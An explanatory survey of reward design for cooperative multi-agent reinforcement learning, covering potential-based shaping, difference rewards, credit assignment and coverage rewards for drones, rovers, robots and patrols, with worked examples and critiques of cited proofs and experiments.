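Without anchoring, an agent might switch between landmarks from one moment to the next. Anchoring also settles which agent goes to which landmark. Three interchangeable agents can cover three landmarks in six ways, and all six are good solutions if the agents only need to end up at different landmarks. The potential favours one of them arbitrarily, based on the order in which the program lists the agents and landmarks. That assignment may make two agents cross paths when swapping their landmarks would shorten the routes.

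With the sparse reward alone, the agents didn't learn to cover any of the landmarks. With the potential, they learned to cover all of them. The effect is large, but the potential gave the shaped agents a ready-made plan. The potential relies on the designer knowing where the landmarks are, on there being one for each agent, and on any agent being able to do any job, and none of these conditions holds in a survey of unknown terrain.

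A second version, which scored slightly better, also lowers the potential when an agent's action points away from its landmark. This potential depends on actions as well as states, so the original theorem doesn't cover it directly. Xiao and colleagues correct for this by adding the potential back when they update the policy. Their proof is weaker than the equilibrium theorem. It shows that training ends near a point where small changes to an agent's policy don't help in the original task, and it assumes value estimates that are linear in known features.

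### A potential for search

The same study includes a pursuit task, in which several predators chase a faster prey. The potential has the same form, but uses each predator's distance to the prey instead of to a landmark. Computing it requires the prey's position. For a hidden target, a simulator could supply the position and the guarantee would still hold. But a drone would then earn reward for approaching a target it cannot locate, so much of the signal would act as noise in its training.

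One potential suited to search is the detection probability P from the search objective, calculated from the team's record of its looks so far. With γ = 1, each unsuccessful look earns the amount it adds to P, so the team gets useful feedback even when it finds nothing. If the two drones have q = 0.5 and several rounds of looking, a second look at A earns more than a first look at B, whereas a potential based on area covered would give nothing for the second look at A. The final step of the episode subtracts all of these added rewards, leaving only the reward for the find.

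This potential assumes a stationary target, independent misses, and reasonable values for the prior and q. If these assumptions are wrong, the potential will guide the agents poorly, but it won't change the equilibria of the search. A plain bonus based on the same mistaken numbers could change them. Devlin and Kudenko expect their argument to apply to potentials based on observations instead of the full state, but they warn that the agents may not settle on any stable behaviour if the potential is unsuitable.

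### Shaping that changes during training

So far Φ has been a fixed rule. The search potential takes new values as the team looks around, but the rule that produces them stays the same, so the ordinary theorem covers it as long as the state includes the record of looks. Some methods revise the rule itself during training, for instance by using the learner's latest value estimates as potentials.

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that revision can be safe. With Φₖ as the version in force at step k, the shaping reward becomes

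Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The program scores a state when the agent arrives and reuses that score when the agent leaves, so the shaping terms cancel. This method also preserves a game's equilibria when several agents receive shaping rewards.

Bahrpeyma's 2026 framework is mostly useful for its account of how this goes wrong in practice. Many algorithms store old steps and learn from them again later. Suppose a state's score was 5 when an agent passed through it and has since risen to 8. If the program updates the arrival score to 8 but leaves the stored departure score at 5, the agent gains 3 just for passing through the state. Recomputing both scores with the current potential avoids this, but then the learner faces a slightly different problem after every revision. If the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or stored data, the proof applies to a larger process that includes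 the learner's internal state, and it doesn't show that the original task keeps the same best policies.

Bahrpeyma also describes a 2015 guarantee that proved false. Harutyunyan and colleagues had proposed a way to turn any advice into a changing potential, supposedly without affecting the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues later showed, in theory and in experiments, that the method can change the best policy, and that repairing it removed much of its benefit. *MARS-RA* (2026), which estimates each agent's contribution and uses the scores as changing potentials, still cites the 2015 claim as part of the case that its shaping is safe. The 2015 result can't support that case, though the 2012 result may if the program pairs its scores correctly.

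### Splitting one final reward into many

Some methods divide up the existing reward instead of using a designed potential. *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) starts from a team reward that arrives only at the end of an episode. A neural network processes the finished episode and assigns a weight to each time step, then to each agent within that step. The step weights sum to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights sum to 1 within each step. If the team reward is 10, an agent with weight 0.5 in a step with weight 0.2 receives 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 for that step.

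TAR² was tested in three football tasks and three combat scenarios. Agents trained with MAPPO, and the usual frequent rewards were held back until the end of each episode. They learned faster and reached higher returns with TAR² than with an even split of the reward or several learned alternatives. In football, they matched or beat agents that received hand-designed rewards at every step. Performance fell substantially when the network no longer received information about how the episode ended, and training became unstable without the requirement that the weights sum to 1.

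TAR²'s results are good, but the proof that it preserves the best policies doesn't work. The proof defines a "potential" for each moment as the final team reward multiplied by the weights so far. That number depends on how the episode will end, so it isn't a property of the current state. It also doesn't cancel out, because each agent in the proof receives the team reward plus its own share of it, and the share can vary with behaviour. An agent with a 20% share of a team reward of 10 gets 12, while one with an 80% share of a team reward of 8 gets 14.4, so an agent could gain by claiming more credit for a worse result. The guarantee would hold if the shares were fixed, but then the method couldn't assign credit.

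### Learning a reward from rankings

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, replace the sparse reward with frequent rewards produced by a network. They train the network on pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour so that its rewards rank each pair in the same order as the original reward. They prove that an agent's best replies don't change if, with the other agents' policies held fixed, the new reward ranks all of that agent's possible trajectories in the original order. If this holds for every agent, the equilibria don't change either.

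The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic. When outcomes are random, a new reward can keep them in the same order and still change which choice is best. Suppose one route earns 4 for certain and another earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The risky route is better on average, at 5, but a new reward that turns the 4 into a 9 makes the safe route better without changing the order of the three outcomes. Teammates that choose their actions partly at random, as the agents in the experiments do, create this kind of risk even in a deterministic environment. Training also encourages the correct ranking but doesn't ensure it. The theorem is therefore better seen as motivation for the design than as a guarantee about the trained system.

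The experiments put 8, 16 or 32 agents on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles, where each agent had to reach one destination after another without blocking the others. Agents earned 0.01 for each waypoint on their route, but received the accumulated amount only every 20 steps. Over ten training runs per condition, ARMS collected more reward than unshaped training or shaping with a potential based on distance to the destination, most clearly with 16 and 32 agents. It had no advantage when rewards arrived immediately. The results with delayed rewards show that a shaping reward formally guaranteed to preserve the team's goal can help less than one with a weaker guarantee.

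ARMS also had a characteristic failure when agents explored too little. They moved back and forth over a waypoint, collecting its small reward about half the time. The reward network then had data on little else, so it had little basis for valuing anything better, and the agents continued. More exploration broke the cycle. However, the loophole was in the original waypoint reward, and a method that preserves the original ranking will also preserve its loopholes.

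## Should agents be paid for the team's result or their own part?

If every agent receives the team reward, they all have the right goal, but in a large team an agent's own actions barely affect its reward. Individual rewards give each agent a clearer signal, but agents may then collect rewards for actions that add nothing to the team's result. The outcome depends heavily on the exact reward rule, even with two drones and two sites.

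### Five rules for two drones

In the coverage version of the problem, site A is worth 3, site B is worth 1, and a second drone at the same site adds nothing. Here are five ways to reward each drone:

- Full value: the drone receives the value of its site, whoever else is there.
- Equal split: the drones at a site share its value equally.
- Team reward: each drone receives the total value of the sites the team visits.
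- Difference reward: each drone receives the team reward minus what the team would have earned without that drone.
- Sole visitor: the drone receives the value of its site only if no other drone is there.

The table lists what a drone earns by going to A or B, depending on where its partner goes.

| Rule | Partner at A: go to A / go to B | Partner at B: go to A / go to B | Where the drones settle | Team value |
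|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full value | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | Both at A | 3 |
| Equal split | 1.5 / 1 | 3 / 0.5 | Both at A | 3 |
| Team reward | 3 / 4 | 4 / 1 | One at each site | 4 |
| Difference reward | 0 / 1 | 3 / 0 | One at each site | 4 |
| Sole visitor | 0 / 1 | 3 / 0 | One at each site | 4 |

Under the first two rules, a drone gets a higher reward at A wherever its partner goes, so both drones go to A. Under the other three, a drone does best at whichever site its partner hasn't chosen.

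The equal split fails even though the two rewards always add up to the team reward. A drone that moves from B to join its partner at A gains 0.5, but its partner loses 1.5. Under this rule, two drones will both go to A whenever A is worth more than twice as much as B.

The last three rules also have an equilibrium in which each drone chooses A with probability 3/4, which gives an average team value of 3.25. Two drones that share one network and have no identity tags can't do better than this, because they always have the same probability of choosing A.

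The difference reward and the sole-visitor rule are identical in one-off coverage but not in search. When each look at the correct site succeeds half the time, both drones should start at A. The difference reward leads both drones to start there, but the sole-visitor rule gives no reward for a second look at A, so the drones split up.

### Why the difference reward points the right way

Let z stand for what all the agents do and G(z) for the team reward. Agent i's difference reward is

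Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z without i).

Suppose agent i alone changes its behaviour, which turns z into z′. Its difference reward changes by

Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = [G(z′) − G(z′ without i)] − [G(z) − G(z without i)] = G(z′) − G(z).

The two "without i" terms cancel because z and z′ differ only in what agent i does. So when one agent changes its action, its difference reward and the team reward always change by the same amount. The equilibria are therefore the same as under the team reward, including the bad ones.

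The cancellation can fail in a task with many steps, where one agent's behaviour affects what the others do later. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer call their version of the difference reward "wonderful life utility". They calculate its second term by deleting the agent from the record of what happened, which avoids simulating a world without it. But the record still contains the agent's effects on its teammates, and they warn that the guarantee doesn't hold when such effects exist.

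For example, suppose a drone covers a site worth 1 while its partner covers sites worth 4, for a total of 5. If the drone instead takes a site worth 3 from its partner, the partner is left with 1 and the team's total falls to 4. Deleting the drone from the record leaves 4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so its difference reward rises from 1 to 3 even though the team does worse. Rerunning the episode without the drone fixes this, because the partner then earns 4 in both cases and the drone receives 1 for cooperating and 0 for taking its partner's site. This method requires an extra simulation for every agent.

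### A signal clear enough to learn from

The research behind difference rewards began when Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked which individual rewards would lead many independent learners to a good result for the whole system. They wanted rewards that align with the system's goal and that each agent can realistically learn to increase.

*Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains* (Agogino and Tumer, 2005) measures both properties. Alignment is the share of changes to one agent's state, with everything else held fixed, that move the agent's reward and the team reward in the same direction. Learnability is the ratio of how much the agent's reward changes when its own state changes to how much it changes when the other agents' states do. The team reward has perfect alignment but usually poor learnability, while a reward that ignores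 the other agents has infinite learnability but may have poor alignment.

The team reward gets noisier as the team grows. Suppose each of n drones works in its own area, and random exploration makes each drone's contribution to the team reward vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. For any one drone, the others then add noise with a standard deviation of √(n − 1), which is 1 in a team of 2 and 10 in a team of 101. The number of trials needed to detect a given improvement grows roughly with the square of the noise, so a drone in the larger team needs about 100 times as many. The difference reward removes all of this noise because the other drones' contributions appear in both of its terms and cancel out.

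A difference reward doesn't remove noise from teammates that compete for the same site. With two drones and a partner that chooses at random, going to A earns a team reward of 3 or 4 but a difference reward of 0 or 3, which varies more. The difference reward's advantage comes in larger teams, where most teammates are at other sites.

Wolpert and colleagues tested this with 168 agents that each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6) to the team, which peaks at six visitors. Averaged over 50 runs, the difference reward led to the best possible result, the team reward came second, and splitting each night's value equally among its visitors came last.

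The equal split does so badly because the formula gives each visitor a share of e^(−x/6), which leads every agent to look for the emptiest night. They end up with about 24 visitors on each night and a total value of 3.1. The best arrangement has six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total of 13.2. An agent on the packed night has a difference reward of almost zero, but it would get slightly less by becoming the seventh visitor on one of the other nights, so it stays.

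### The rover experiments

*Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems* (Agogino and Tumer, 2004) compared rewards for simulated planetary rovers. The rovers had 15 steps to observe points of interest on a 100-by-115-unit plane. Closer observations were worth more, and only the closest observation of each point counted for the team. Each rover sensed points and other rovers in four directions, and a small neural network turned these readings into movement. The rovers improved their networks by trying random changes and discarding the worst performers.

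The three rewards were the team reward, the difference reward and an "own part" reward. The last gave a rover the value of everything it observed, as if it were alone. In the first test, ten rovers faced the same map in every episode. Rovers given the own-part reward improved quickly and then levelled off, while those given the team reward improved more slowly but eventually overtook them. The difference reward beat both by a wide margin. It also did best when points lost value after each observation, and when thirty rovers faced a new map every episode.

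Agogino and Tumer report improvements of up to 600% over the team reward. The 600% figure can't refer to raw scores in the thirty-rover test, because all plotted scores there lie between about 1,100 and 1,450, so the largest gap is about a third.

All the 2005 experiments used thirty rovers and added random errors to their movements. The fixed map had fifteen points worth 3 each on one side and a single point worth 10 on the other. The changing map had 100 equally valuable points in new positions each episode. The experiments also included a difference reward that counted only rovers within one step's travel, which used less than 3% of the information about the other rovers' positions.

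| Reward | Fixed map | Changing map |
|---|---|---|
| Own part | Fast start, mediocre result | Got worse with training |
| Team reward | Slow, but overtook own part | Poor |
| Difference reward | Very good | Best |
| Difference reward, nearby rovers only | Best | Good |

The decline in the second column is the clearest evidence that a reward can be easy to learn from and still be harmful. The rovers learned to approach valuable points that others were already observing. On the fixed map, the own-part reward also discouraged them from crossing between the two groups of points, even when crossing would have helped the team. Before training any rovers, Agogino and Tumer predicted these patterns by measuring alignment and learnability on states sampled from random behaviour. A designer can use the same check to reject a bad reward before training.

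The results are harder to interpret because the 2005 paper defines the difference reward correctly but then simplifies it incorrectly. The simplified formula gives the closest rover the full value of its observation, without subtracting what the second-closest rover would have contributed. If the experiments used this formula, they tested a rule that is similar to a difference reward but lacks its guarantee.

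### Robots that can only measure time

A simulator can calculate what the team's reward would have been without a given rover, but a physical robot that can't communicate with its teammates doesn't have this information. In *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, Kaminka and Douchan (2025) tried to derive a usable reward for robots that search for items, carry them home and often get in each other's way.

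Each robot can measure the A seconds it spends resolving a collision and the P seconds it then works before the next one. An earlier reward encouraged each robot to minimise A/(A + P), the share of its own time lost to collisions. This can encourage pushing, because a robot entering the collection area should usually let others out first but loses time by backing off.

Kaminka and Douchan start from the total of these lost shares across the swarm and work out each robot's marginal contribution to it. In practice, the robot minimises roughly

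(A + estimated delay to others) / (A + P).

Suppose a robot on a 20-second cycle loses 2 seconds by pushing through and delays three neighbours by 4 seconds each, while backing off would lose it 5 seconds and delay nobody. If only its own time counts, pushing through is better, because the robot loses 0.1 of a cycle instead of 0.25. But pushing through loses the team 0.7 of a cycle in total, so backing off is better when everyone's delay counts.

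But the robot can't observe its neighbours' delays. Kaminka and Douchan estimate them by multiplying the number of nearby robots by a typical delay, usually based on the robot's own past collisions. Most of these estimates are the same whether the robot pushes or backs off, so they can't penalise pushing directly. They act more like a fixed penalty for each collision, which favours manoeuvres that keep the robot clear of others for longer.

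The results depended on the estimate and the learning algorithm. In a warehouse simulation, the uncorrected reward did best with standard Q-learning, but a corrected reward did best with a version of Q-learning adapted to intervals of different lengths. The physical tests used four or eight robots, each 6.5 centimetres wide, on a table 150 by 80 centimetres. After a collision, a robot could move towards open space for either half a second or ten seconds. Four robots collected most when they all used the short manoeuvre, while eight did best with a mixture of the two. The tests show that robots can learn useful behaviour from their own clocks, but not that accounting for other robots' delays caused the improvement.

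Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, simplifies the reward by assuming that the collision wouldn't have happened without the robot in question. If a second of work is worth as much as a second of avoidance costs, the robot now maximises

P − A − 2(n − 1)Ā,

where n is the number of robots nearby, including itself, and Ā is its own average avoidance time. The factor of 2 is there because each delayed neighbour loses a second of work and also pays the cost of a second of avoidance. Kaminka reports that this approach has repeatedly beaten manually tuned collision avoidance, but notes that nobody has proved that the robots will converge on the best joint behaviour. In some experiments, they learned to move around achieving almost nothing. Their search method was ineffective, but the reward still counted time spent searching as productive.

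*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) tested the simplified reward with 4 to 36 simulated robots in three arenas. One learner stored a separate value for each of the 256 combinations of readings from eight sensors. A second, modular learner used one small learner per sensor and combined their recommendations. Replacing the difference reward with the selfish reward P − A made the first learner perform much worse but had little effect on the modular one, and Shtossel and Kaminka have no explanation for this. In the first arena, with up to twelve robots, all methods, including choosing a random direction after each near-collision, performed about equally well. The choice of reward seems to matter only when the arena is crowded, and only for some learners.

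### Moving from individual to shared rewards

Designers can also begin training with mostly individual rewards and share them more later. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the five-a-side video game Dota 2 in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a weight called team spirit, τ. If ρᵢ is the reward that agent i earns before sharing and ρ̄ is the team's average, the agent receives

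rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

At τ = 0 each agent keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all agents receive the average. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 in the main training run and from 0.3 to 0.8 in a later, simpler run. The goal was full sharing, but a low τ early in training reduced noise while agents were learning basic skills such as fighting.

This works in the two-drone problem with the equal split. If both drones are at A, each receives 1.5, and a drone that moves to B receives 1 + τ. A drone therefore gains by moving only when τ exceeds 0.5, so both drones choose A when τ is 0.3, and one goes to A and the other to B when τ is 0.8.

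Team spirit doesn't work with the full-value rule. Both drones receive 3 at A, and one that moves to B receives at most 2, even when τ = 1. The individual rewards count site A twice, and averaging them doesn't correct this. Team spirit leads to the team's goal only if the sum of the individual rewards measures that goal.

OpenAI changed other settings during the same runs, so beating the champions doesn't show how much team spirit contributed. In a smaller experiment with no intermediate rewards, the five agents trained only on whether their team won or lost. They still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, though they needed much more data.

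### Leaving credit to the learning algorithm

Designers can also keep the plain team reward and have the algorithm estimate each agent's contribution. Urgun and Gungor list COMA, value decomposition and MAPPO's centralised critic as common approaches.

COMA trains a critic to predict the team's return for any joint action. It then compares the action an agent took with the average over the actions it might have taken, while holding its teammates' actions fixed:

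advantage of aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) · Q(s, a with aᵢ replaced by a′ᵢ).

Q is the critic's prediction, πᵢ(a′ᵢ) is the probability that agent i picks action a′ᵢ, and the sum runs over all its possible actions. Suppose one drone is at A and the other chooses either site with equal probability. Going to A gives a team return of 3 and going to B gives 4. The average is 3.5, so A has an advantage of −0.5 and B has an advantage of +0.5. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes that COMA and difference rewards both remove variation caused by teammates while preserving the team's policy gradient, the average direction in which training changes the policies. COMA doesn't require calculating the real team reward without an agent, but it does require accurate predictions for actions that the agents may rarely have tried.

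Value decomposition can struggle with coverage. Given equal amounts of data on all four combinations of sites, VDN's best-fitting sum of individual scores is wrong for every combination:

| Drones' choices | True team value | VDN's best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 3 | 4 |
| One at each site | 4 | 3 |
| Both at B | 1 | 2 |

Each drone's score is higher for A, so they both go there. As they visit A together more often, the new data lower the prediction for that choice, and continued exploration may lead them to split up. But the algorithm initially recommends the wrong plan, even though the team reward is correct and the data contain no noise.

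### When agents need one another

Difference rewards usually don't add up to the team reward. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three agents whose difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3. These total 15, one more than the team's value, because some of the value comes from agents working together and is counted more than once. In coverage, the total can instead be too low. When both drones are at A, each has a difference reward of 0, although the team earns 3.

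This doesn't affect alignment, which depends only on how an agent's reward changes with its behaviour. It can matter when software sums the individual rewards before training, because the sum is a different objective from the team reward.

The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, gives agents shares that always add up to the team reward. Each agent's share is what it adds to the team reward, averaged over every order in which the agents could join the team. If both drones are at A, the first to join adds 3 and the second adds 0, so each receives 1.5. In this problem the Shapley value is therefore the same as the equal split, which sends both drones to A. Computing it exactly for ten agents requires the value of all 1,024 subsets of the team, whereas difference rewards need one extra evaluation per agent. For coverage-like goals, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular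 Reward* (2026) instead puts the agents in a fixed order and rewards each for what it adds to those before it.

Some tasks need several agents at once. Suppose three robots must lift a crate together to earn a team reward of 9. The first two to arrive each get a difference reward of 0 while they wait. When the third arrives and they lift the crate, each robot gets 9, because removing any one of them would leave the crate on the ground. If each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.1, the first robot loses reward by staying unless others are likely to join it soon.

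The team reward has the same problem, since the two rewards always change by the same amount. The robots need other guidance to discover that gathering is worthwhile. A potential that rises as robots near the crate would give the first robot to approach an early reward without changing the equilibria. Kaminka's time-based reward doesn't yet cover such tasks, because it counts every encounter between robots as an interruption to their work.

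## What rewards make a team spread out and cover an area?

Rewarding agents for being in valuable places can send them all to the same place. Palma-Borda, Guzmán and Belmonte (2025), in *Cooperative Patrol Routing*, encountered this problem when they trained simulated police patrols for three districts of Málaga. They divided the districts into squares 50 metres wide and valued each square based on how many crimes the police had recorded there. A shift lasts 50 steps of about ten minutes each, and at each step a patrol stays put or moves to a neighbouring square. Teams of two, five or ten patrols had to visit as many high-crime squares as possible in one shift.

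The first reward added up the values of the squares where the patrols stood at each step. All the patrols went to one high-value square and stayed there. The sum counts a square once for every patrol on it and again at every step, so five patrols that stay on a square worth 100 earn 500 per step. Counting each square only once per step would give the patrols a reason to stand on different squares, but no reason to move to new ones.

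Next, they divided each square's value by the number of visits to it. The patrols now gathered and stayed in one high-value neighbourhood, neglecting isolated hotspots. Dividing by visits makes the value fall slowly. A square worth 100 still gives 20 on its fifth visit, twice as much as an unvisited square worth 10. Over m visits it gives 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m), which grows without limit, so circling a few rich squares can earn more than a long trip to a lone hotspot.

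The final reward has an individual part for each patrol. In the two smaller districts, a patrol earns σ/(10v) on the v-th visit to a square with value σ. The first visit adds a bonus of 50 if σ is at least 10, and 5 otherwise. A patrol that leaves the district loses 25, and one on a square where σ/(10v) has fallen below 1 loses 12.5. For a square worth 200, the first visit earns 70, the second 10 and the twentieth 1, but the twenty-first brings a net loss of about 11.5, so a patrol that stays in one place eventually loses reward.

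Each patrol receives its own part plus the sum of everyone's parts, so its own part counts twice. Palma-Borda and colleagues added the extra copy to discourage lazy agents, which contribute little but still receive the team reward.

They compared the trained patrols with a greedy rule that always moves a patrol to the most valuable neighbouring square. With five patrols starting at hotspots and seeing up to three squares away, the teams visited these shares of the highest-crime squares:

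| District | Top 3% of squares: trained / greedy | Top 20% of squares: trained / greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Zone 3 | 100% / 76% | 78% / 31% |
| Zone 9 | 100% / 63% | 78% / 20% |
| Zone 10 | 58% / 55% | 33% / 33% |

Zone 10 is larger and its crime is more spread out. Palma-Borda and colleagues doubled the first-visit bonuses and reduced the penalties for this district. With ten patrols starting at hotspots, the trained patrols still reached at most 59% of the top 3% of squares, while the greedy rule reached 81%.

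The training reward was also a poor measure of coverage. In the two smaller districts, teams of ten earned the lowest training rewards, because the extra patrols found the best squares already taken and incurred penalties. But in zone 3, under the settings in the table, ten patrols visited 89% of the top 20% of squares, compared with 78% for five. The final reward clearly worked better than the first two, but it introduced the penalties, the first-visit bonuses and the double-counted individual part together, so their separate effects are unknown.

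### The usual terms and their side effects

Most coverage rewards combine a few standard terms. In the table, m is the number of agents viewing the same place, d is the distance to the nearest teammate, d₀ is the distance at which crowding starts to matter, and c sets the size of a penalty. Uncertainty ranges from 0 for a well-known cell to 1 for an unknown one.

| Term | Simple version | Behaviour it prevents | Behaviour it can cause |
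|---|---|---|---|
| New area | + newly covered value | Standing on one valuable site | Leaving before a difficult observation is finished |
| Division by overlap | gain ÷ m | Earning full credit for a duplicate view | Crowding at a site rich enough to share |
| Fixed overlap penalty | −c for each cell with m ≥ 2 | Duplicate views | Avoiding places where joint observation helps |
| Crowding penalty | −c · max(0, 1 − d/d₀) | Clustering | Avoiding doorways, or moving apart to places with nothing to see |
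| Uncertainty-weighted overlap | −c · (1 − uncertainty) for each cell with m ≥ 2 | Duplicate views of well-known cells | Duplicate views of unknown cells |

Pham, Conover and Bera (2026), in *COLMAR*, combine several of these terms to train up to four agents that build a 3D model of an indoor space. Leaving out time steps, agent i receives

rᵢ = w · (gᵢ + bᵢ)/mᵢ + team bonus − penalties.

Here gᵢ is the share of pixels in the agent's view where its latest measurement shows a surface nearer than the map had shown, bᵢ is a bonus for discovering a new cell, and w sets the weight of the whole term. The team bonus is proportional to the number of cells the team has just discovered, divided by the number of active agents. The penalties are for collisions, crowding and back-and-forth movement.

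Dividing by mᵢ has the same weakness as the equal split in the two-drone problem. If two agents each have a gain of 0.3 from the same region, each receives 0.15, and neither will leave for a region worth 0.1, although the team would gain if one did. Division can also give agents too little credit. Two agents on opposite sides of a pillar each map surfaces that the other can't see, but if the program treats the pillar as one region, it halves the credit for both.

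Pham and colleagues retrained the agents with parts of the reward removed:

| Reward | Area covered | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 80.9% | 0.07 |
| Without the individual coverage term | 79.0% | 0.08 |
| Without the team bonus | 79.6% | 0.08 |
| Without any penalties | 74.9% | 0.14 |

Both positive terms reward new cells, which may be why removing either one made so little difference. Removing the penalties reduced coverage more, but Pham and colleagues removed all of them at once. Agents that collide less can also map more, so the drop in coverage isn't necessarily due to crowding.

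A fixed overlap penalty is hard to set without knowing what the sites are worth. In the two-drone problem, where A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, suppose each drone receives the full value of its site, minus a penalty c if both choose the same site. A drone with its partner at A will go to B only if 3 − c is less than 1, so c must exceed 2. But a large penalty can discourage drones from taking useful routes. If a drone has to spend two steps in a corridor that its partner is watching, with a penalty of 0.6 per step, it won't cross the corridor to reach a site worth 1.

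Soltani, Eskandarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Vision-Based Coverage Optimization in Mobile Wireless Sensor Networks*, penalise overlap and unnecessary movement in a network of mobile sensors. In simulations of one 500-by-500-metre field, 200 sensors covered 89.4% of the area and 300 covered only 86.8%. Extra sensors shouldn't reduce the best achievable coverage, so the larger team learned a worse arrangement. The sensors also earned rewards for reaching positions the designers had defined as optimal, which makes the effect of the overlap penalty hard to isolate.

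Rizvi and Boyle (2026), in *Hybrid Belief–Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Coordinated Spatial Exploration*, make the penalty for overlap depend on how much information the team already has. Their drones provide wireless service over a 2-kilometre square, with no advance information about where the demand is. In their example, the penalty is 0 over a cell that no drone has visited, 0.5 over a cell whose information is partly out of date, and 0.9 over a cell the team has good information about. A fixed penalty would be 1 in all three cases. Rizvi and Boyle want the drones to be free to explore unknown places together, but to separate once they have good information about an area.

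The idea is sensible, but their simulator gives joint observation no advantage. Each cell produces one observation per step, and its uncertainty falls by the same amount, however many drones are looking at it. Waiving the penalty may stop drones from avoiding unknown areas, but a second drone adds no information there. Rizvi and Boyle's main comparisons vary how training begins, so they don't test the penalty. When sensors are unreliable, a second look does help, and the reward should ideally depend on how much information it adds.

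### Rewarding what each agent adds

The submodular policy-gradient method of Liu and colleagues rewards coverage directly by giving every agent, at each step, a difference reward based on the value the team covers. One baseline gives the whole team a reward equal to its progress since the previous step, Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁, where Fₜ is the value covered at step t.

In the grid task described earlier, the agents started close together and trained in episodes of 100 steps. The tests lasted 2,000 steps, and in some of them agents joined and left during the run. With neural-network policies, agents learned faster and reached higher coverage with the difference reward than with the progress reward on all three kinds of map. Both methods converged within 5,000 training episodes. With a table of action probabilities instead of a network, the difference reward needed about 20,000 episodes.

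This comparison changes what the reward measures as well as who receives it. Suppose a team's coverage starts at 0 and is 1, 3, 4, 4 and 4 over five steps. Its progress rewards, the increases at each step, are 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 4. A team that covers nothing until the last step and then covers 4 also earns 4. Without discounting, the progress reward depends only on coverage at the end, whereas the tests measured coverage throughout. Discounting favours early progress, but the reward and the tests still measure different things.

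Liu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of difference rewards and a shared team reward in a target-tracking task, keeping the network and update rule the same. Agents given difference rewards learned faster and tracked targets better. When agents used graph networks, which let each agent process information about a varying number of neighbours, only those given difference rewards learned effectively.

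Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare*, apply a similar idea to a set of inspection routes. Each policy runs in its own copy of the map, so the routes can't physically interfere with one another. A policy's credit at each step is

places the team would miss without this policy + 0.5/(number of policies that have visited its current place).

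If two policies visit the same place, the first part gives neither any credit for it, even though the team would no longer cover it if both left. The second part gives each 0.25 while they are there. Cao and colleagues use these credits to divide exploration bonuses without changing their total.

Across seven test tasks, Cao and colleagues' method visited an average of 16.29% more states than a baseline that rewarded all the policies for the variety of states they visited together. In control experiments, reversing the credits or using fixed unequal weights gave results close to those with no credit, so the benefit came from giving more credit to the policies that added coverage. In a simulated orchard with 107 units to inspect, six different policies viewed 17.84 units on average with 40 moves each, while six runs of a single policy viewed 8.28. The method suits planning a set of routes,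 but the experiments don't test whether agents can adjust to one another in a shared space.

### How much coverage can selfish agents guarantee?

Game theorists study a simplified version of this problem, called a covering game. Each agent chooses a site from those it can reach, and its reward depends on the site's value and the number of agents there. The team's value F is the total value of the covered sites, with each site counted once. An equilibrium may have a lower F than the best arrangement, and game theorists try to find out how much lower.

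In 2002, Vetta proved a bound that holds when each agent receives at least what it adds to the team's coverage and the rewards add up to no more than the team's value. Let a be an equilibrium and a* the best arrangement.

1. No agent gains by switching to its site in a*, so its current reward is at least what its presence there would add to the other agents' coverage.
2. Because coverage has diminishing returns, these additions together are worth at least F(a*) − F(a).
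3. The agents' rewards therefore total at least F(a*) − F(a). They also total at most F(a), so F(a) is at least half of F(a*).

The difference reward and the equal split both meet the two conditions. Giving every visitor the full value of the site doesn't, because the rewards can total more than the team's value. For example, if ten drones are rewarded this way and there is one site worth 100 and nine worth 99, all ten drones go to the site worth 100 and cover about a tenth of the available value.

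Half of the optimal value is the most that the difference reward can guarantee. In the earlier example where greedy assignment reached 3 instead of 5.9, one drone took A, the only site its partner could reach. This assignment is also an equilibrium under the difference reward, because the first drone would lose 0.1 by moving from A (worth 3) to B (worth 2.9), and its partner would add nothing by joining it at A. Splitting a site's value equally among the drones there solves this case. The second drone joins A for a reward of 1.5, and the first then prefers to move to B for 2.9.

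But the equal split can attract too many agents to one site. Suppose ten drones can all reach one site worth 100 and nine sites worth 9 each. A drone at the large site earns at least 10, so all ten go there and cover a value of 100 out of 181. Under the difference reward, they would spread out and cover all ten sites.

In 2009 Gairing found a compromise rule for sharing a site's value among the agents there. In a large team, each agent receives the full value if it is alone at the site, about 0.42 of the value if two agents are there, 0.25 if there are three, and 0.18 if there are four. Every equilibrium then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for covering problems in general. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden later showed that a designer can use a linear programme to calculate a sharing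 rule's worst-case guarantee and to search for the best rule.

For large teams, the guaranteed shares of the best coverage are:

| Reward | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward or difference reward | 50% | 100% |
| Equal split | 50% | 50% |
| Gairing's rule | 63% | 63% |

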